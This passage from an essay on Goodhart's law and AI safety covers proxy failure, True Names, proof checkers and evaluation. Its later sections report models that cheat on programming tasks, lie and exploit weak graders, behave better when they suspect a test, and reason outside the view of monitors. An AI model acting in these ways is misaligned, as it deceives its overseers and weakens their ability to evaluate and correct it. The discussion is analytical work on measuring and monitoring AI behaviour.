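A good test score does not provide such grounds by itself. Suppose a factory can run a machine at any speed x, and its managers measure the value of the output at speeds 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. They get 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, so they adopt the proxy v = 10x, which fits perfectly. But the true objective could be

u = 10x − (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4)(x − 5),

which fits just as well, because the product is zero at every speed they tested.

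| Speed | Proxy v | True value u |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 10 to 50 | the same |
| 6 | 60 | −60 |
| 7 | 70 | −650 |
| 10 | 100 | −15,020 |

An optimizer limited to the tested speeds picks 5, the best of them. If it can go up to 10, it picks 10. Multiplying the product by any other number gives another formula that fits the measurements, so the measurements are compatible with any value at speed 6. Testing more speeds between 1 and 5 would not help, because adding a factor to the product for each new test restores the perfect fit.

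Most people would still choose the straight line, and they would usually be right, because simple patterns often continue. But *Take Goodhart Seriously* notes that far more predictors fit a finite sample than are correct beyond it, and that networks tend to learn simple shortcuts. For example, a network trained to recognize insects in nature photographs may associate them with foliage, and then fail when an insect appears against an unusual background.

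Testing on random cases supports conclusions about other cases drawn in the same way. An optimizer does not draw its cases that way, which is why Fluri and colleagues could find reward models that had low test error but led to high regret. Relying on a proxy beyond such cases requires some reason to think that the untested cases work like the tested ones.

### True Names

Wentworth proposes a True Name as such a reason, meaning a formulation that holds up under any amount of optimization pressure. His example in *Why Agent Foundations?* is a secure device that leaks a radio signal. A small version of this example shows why zero correlation is not enough.

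Suppose the internal signal is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the strength of the leaked radio signal is the square of the internal signal, so either 1 or 4. The correlation between the two is zero, because the positive and negative signals cancel out. Engineers who check only the correlation will conclude the device is secure. But an adversary who picks up a 4 knows the internal signal was 2 or −2, and so learns one of the two bits of information in it.

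If the mutual information between the leak and the internal signal is zero, the leak has the same probabilities whatever the signal is. No statistic computed from the leak can then reveal anything about the signal, so the engineers don't have to guess which statistics an adversary might try.

Wentworth thinks people can recognize a True Name partly by its dependable relationships with other concepts. He suggests that someone trying to define force in 1665 would have started from how hard a push or pull feels. Physicists later found that force equals mass times acceleration in every experiment. This is a main reason people trust a spring to measure force in situations where nobody has tested one.

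He accepts that people sometimes get things right without a True Name. One-time pad encryption, which combines a message with a random key of the same length and never reuses the key, seemed obviously secure long before anyone could prove it. But people have also repeatedly made disastrous mistakes with encryption they trusted. Without a proof, they could not tell their good intuitions from their bad ones.

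### Can anyone confirm a zero?

The commenter TLW argued that no real device has exactly zero mutual information, because if two parts of a device can affect each other at all, the influences between them will almost never cancel exactly. TLW also argued that no sample could confirm zero mutual information, because a sample can show a connection that doesn't exist. Suppose someone tosses two independent fair coins three times, and both coins land heads, heads, tails. Each coin predicts the other perfectly in this sample, so the estimated mutual information is about 0.92 bits per toss, although the true figure is zero. TLW compared Wentworth's proposal to the halting problem, the task of determining whether any given program will ever finish. No algorithm can do this for all programs, and saying "just use a machine that solves the halting problem" does not provide one.

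Wentworth answered this objection with his point about approximation and generalization, and added that engineers don't need a method that works for every possible device. Programmers write software that avoids infinite loops even though nobody can solve the halting problem in general, and engineers can design a particular device to leak almost nothing. TLW replied that programmers can read their own code, whereas people know a physical device only through a limited number of measurements from outside. Another commenter thought this went too far, because engineers know a good deal about how hardware works and can put a thick enough lead wall around the device to bring the leak within whatever tolerance they need.

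A small tolerance does give protection. If the leak carries a millionth of a bit about a secret coin toss, the adversary can guess the toss correctly at most 50.06 per cent of the time. But if the device leaks that much about the same secret on each of a million occasions, the total could be as much as one bit, the whole secret. The tolerance therefore has to be small enough to keep the total leak acceptable over the device's lifetime.

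Another reader described a flaw that remains even if the mutual information is exactly zero. Suppose the secret is a 0 or a 1, and the device's electricity use is also 0 or 1, at random. The radio signal is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. Neither the radio signal nor the electricity use reveals anything about the secret on its own, but someone who observes both can work it out with certainty. The engineers' proof about the radio would be correct, but the device would still be insecure. They should have measured what the adversary could learn from both sources together.

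One of Wentworth's defenders distinguished between overlooking an interaction, such as vibrations that reveal what a circuit is doing, and failing to foresee how an adversary could use a known interaction. A True Name deals with the unforeseen uses and helps people search for overlooked interactions, but the defender doubted that it could make a real device safe against unlimited optimization. Wentworth basically agreed. He added that if a device does something that was proved impossible, the engineers learn that one of their assumptions is false, which may expose a problem nobody had suspected.

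### Proof checkers

Proof checkers show that a formal criterion can withstand heavy optimization. In 2026, AI systems wrote proofs of long-open mathematical problems, and people checked versions of them in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms or from earlier results by fixed rules. An AI can try billions of arguments, including ones that no human could follow, without any risk that a merely persuasive one will pass. A human referee or a reward model would accept some bad arguments, and a long enough search would find one.

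A proof checker uses explicit rules for what counts as a valid step, rather than learning this from examples. The rules cover every possible proof, so the checker does not become less reliable when an AI writes a proof unlike any earlier one. A bug in the checker could still let an invalid proof through, so its designers keep the part that has to be correct small.

Lean checks that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but not whether the statement matches what people meant. Suppose someone asks an AI to write a program that sorts lists and to prove that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and Lean would accept the proof. The statement should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. This kind of omission becomes more dangerous as the AI searches harder, particularly if the loophole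 is easier to reach than a real solution.

Mathematicians usually have some protection against this. The statement of a well-known problem is much shorter than its proof, experts have worked with its definitions for years, and they can settle the wording before the search for a proof begins. They can then read the statement carefully and leave the proof to the computer. If an AI writes both the statement and the proof, its search can also exploit mistakes in the wording.

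A proof that an AI will not harm anyone would need a formal definition of harm and a description of the world in which the AI acts. A checker could confirm that the conclusion follows from these, but people would have to judge whether the definition is right and the description is accurate.

### Could human values have a True Name?

Wentworth leaves open whether human values have a True Name, and says that it might be enough to have a pointer to them, from which the right formulation could be generated automatically. Competitive markets and producers' reputations serve as such a pointer for nails, since factories that compete for builders' business make good nails even though nobody has written a definition of a good nail.

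A commenter replied that this works only in a world much like the present one. It would fail if the factory owner were too clever, the economy too irrational or technology too advanced. Wentworth said that economists have a mathematical account of efficient markets and so know the conditions under which the pointer fails. That is more than people know about most proxies. But a powerful AI is likely to create exactly those conditions, so knowing them would serve mainly as a warning.

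Another commenter was sceptical even of a pointer to people's preferences. Those preferences come from a lifetime of messy experience, contradict one another and are easy to manipulate, and some may concern things that don't exist, such as ghosts. An AI that acts on what someone wants now inherits these problems. If it instead acts so that the person will be glad afterwards, it has a reason to brainwash that person. A third participant suggested that the AI should do only what both the person's present self and their later self would accept as legitimate. The sceptic asked for an exact specification that wasn't messy.

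Wentworth suspects that values seem messy because people don't yet understand them well, not because they are inherently messy. Temperature, force and probability were all vague intuitions before anyone formulated them precisely. As a student, he thought biology was inherently messy, but he later changed his mind. These examples are encouraging, but they come from subjects where experiment or proof could show that a formulation was right. There is no comparable test for a formulation of values, especially in extreme cases where people's values may be undefined.

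The commenter who had criticized the market example illustrated the possibilities with the problem of compressing a billion digits into 100 million. A few simple patterns might explain most of the digits and leave only noise. Simple patterns might instead explain some of the digits, slightly more complicated patterns some more, and so on indefinitely. Or nearly everything might depend on large, tangled programs whose output changes completely if one digit changes. Wentworth's plan looks best in the first case, but nobody knows which case human values resemble.

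Another reader argued that there are options between finding True Names and trusting to luck. On this view, the outcome depends on how strong oversight must be for a trained model to do what its overseers intended, which nobody knows. If moderately strong oversight is sufficient, ordinary tests and monitoring might be enough.

### Models that suspect a test

Tests are becoming harder to interpret because models often suspect they are being tested. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This does not necessarily mean that it behaved differently. But if a model behaves better when it suspects a test, good results may be weak evidence of how it behaves at other times.

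Suppose a model misbehaves 0.1 per cent of the time when it suspects a test and 10 per cent of the time when it doesn't. If it is suspicious in 96 per cent of tests but only 5 per cent of real use, testers will measure a rate of about 0.5 per cent, while users will experience about 9.5 per cent. Counting only the tests in which the model showed no suspicion would help, but that would leave only 4 per cent of them. A thousand tests without any misbehaviour would normally justify 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.3 per cent. If only 40 of those tests count, the same confidence is justified only for a rate below about 7 per cent.

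Some evidence suggests that a model's behaviour can depend on whether it thinks it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment with a programming task designed to tempt models to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 per cent.

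Across all the tempting tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary benchmark problem that had exploitable flaws and was not designed as a trap. It seemed to lie, exaggerate and exploit weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 did. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the findings hold up, much of the apparent improvement was specific to tasks that looked like tests.

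Anthropic has looked for the same effect inside its models. Its investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and an AI judge scored how much the model's awareness of being tested had shaped its behaviour. The judge found that this awareness had influenced a substantive choice in 43 per cent of the test transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. The blogger cheema points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how much to discount the good results.

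Tests can reveal that a model is unsafe even when they can't establish that it is safe, because bad results need less discounting than good ones. After studying Mythos 5's attack on a real software project, Järviniemi and colleagues advised testers to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even if the model reasons that the situation is simulated. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing this, so a model's suspicion that it is in a simulation is a poor reason to dismiss its misbehaviour.

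### Looking inside the model

If tests don't reliably show how a model will behave, developers can try to find out why it behaves as it does. The easiest way is to read the reasoning it writes while it works, but this is becoming less informative. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI and found that many are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

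Interpretability research tries to understand a network's internal activity directly. Anthropic's team long hoped to break networks down into understandable components and explain how these produce behaviour. A complete explanation would be the closest thing to Wentworth's bridge simulation, because people could use it to predict a model's behaviour in untested situations. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that this goal has proved difficult and that the team has moved away from it to concentrate on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

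Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text has gone better, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. They can catch a problem that a model doesn't mention, but they don't explain the whole network. A translation tool also has to generalize. Researchers can check it on cases where they know what the model is doing, but they need it most for cases they don't understand. And if developers trained a model until the monitor stopped flagging problems, they would be optimizing against the monitor, and some of the improvement might come from thoughts that it fails to translate.

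### Finding the breaking point in advance

*Take Goodhart Seriously* claims that nobody can locate a proxy's breaking point beforehand because people can't write down the true objective for a general-purpose AI. Without it, they can't calculate how common the proxy's enormous errors are, or where true value will start to fall.

The paper also suggests that harm is a plausible default under continued optimization, since errors could grow in any of the many directions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. This is a reason for concern, but it doesn't measure how likely harm is. If nobody can know how the largest errors are distributed, it is also impossible to know that they are common enough to cause harm.

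People who can judge outcomes can learn something about where a proxy will break down without writing down the true objective. Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n selection correctly predicted the results of much larger searches, but they had a gold model to supply the true scores, and the larger searches were of the same kind as the smaller ones. Developers in a similar position could predict the results of a slightly harder search, run it, and stop if the results differed from the prediction.

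Each new model needs new measurements, because the safe amount of search can differ greatly between models even on the same problems. The method also offers little protection if capabilities make a large jump, or if people can't reverse the first serious error.
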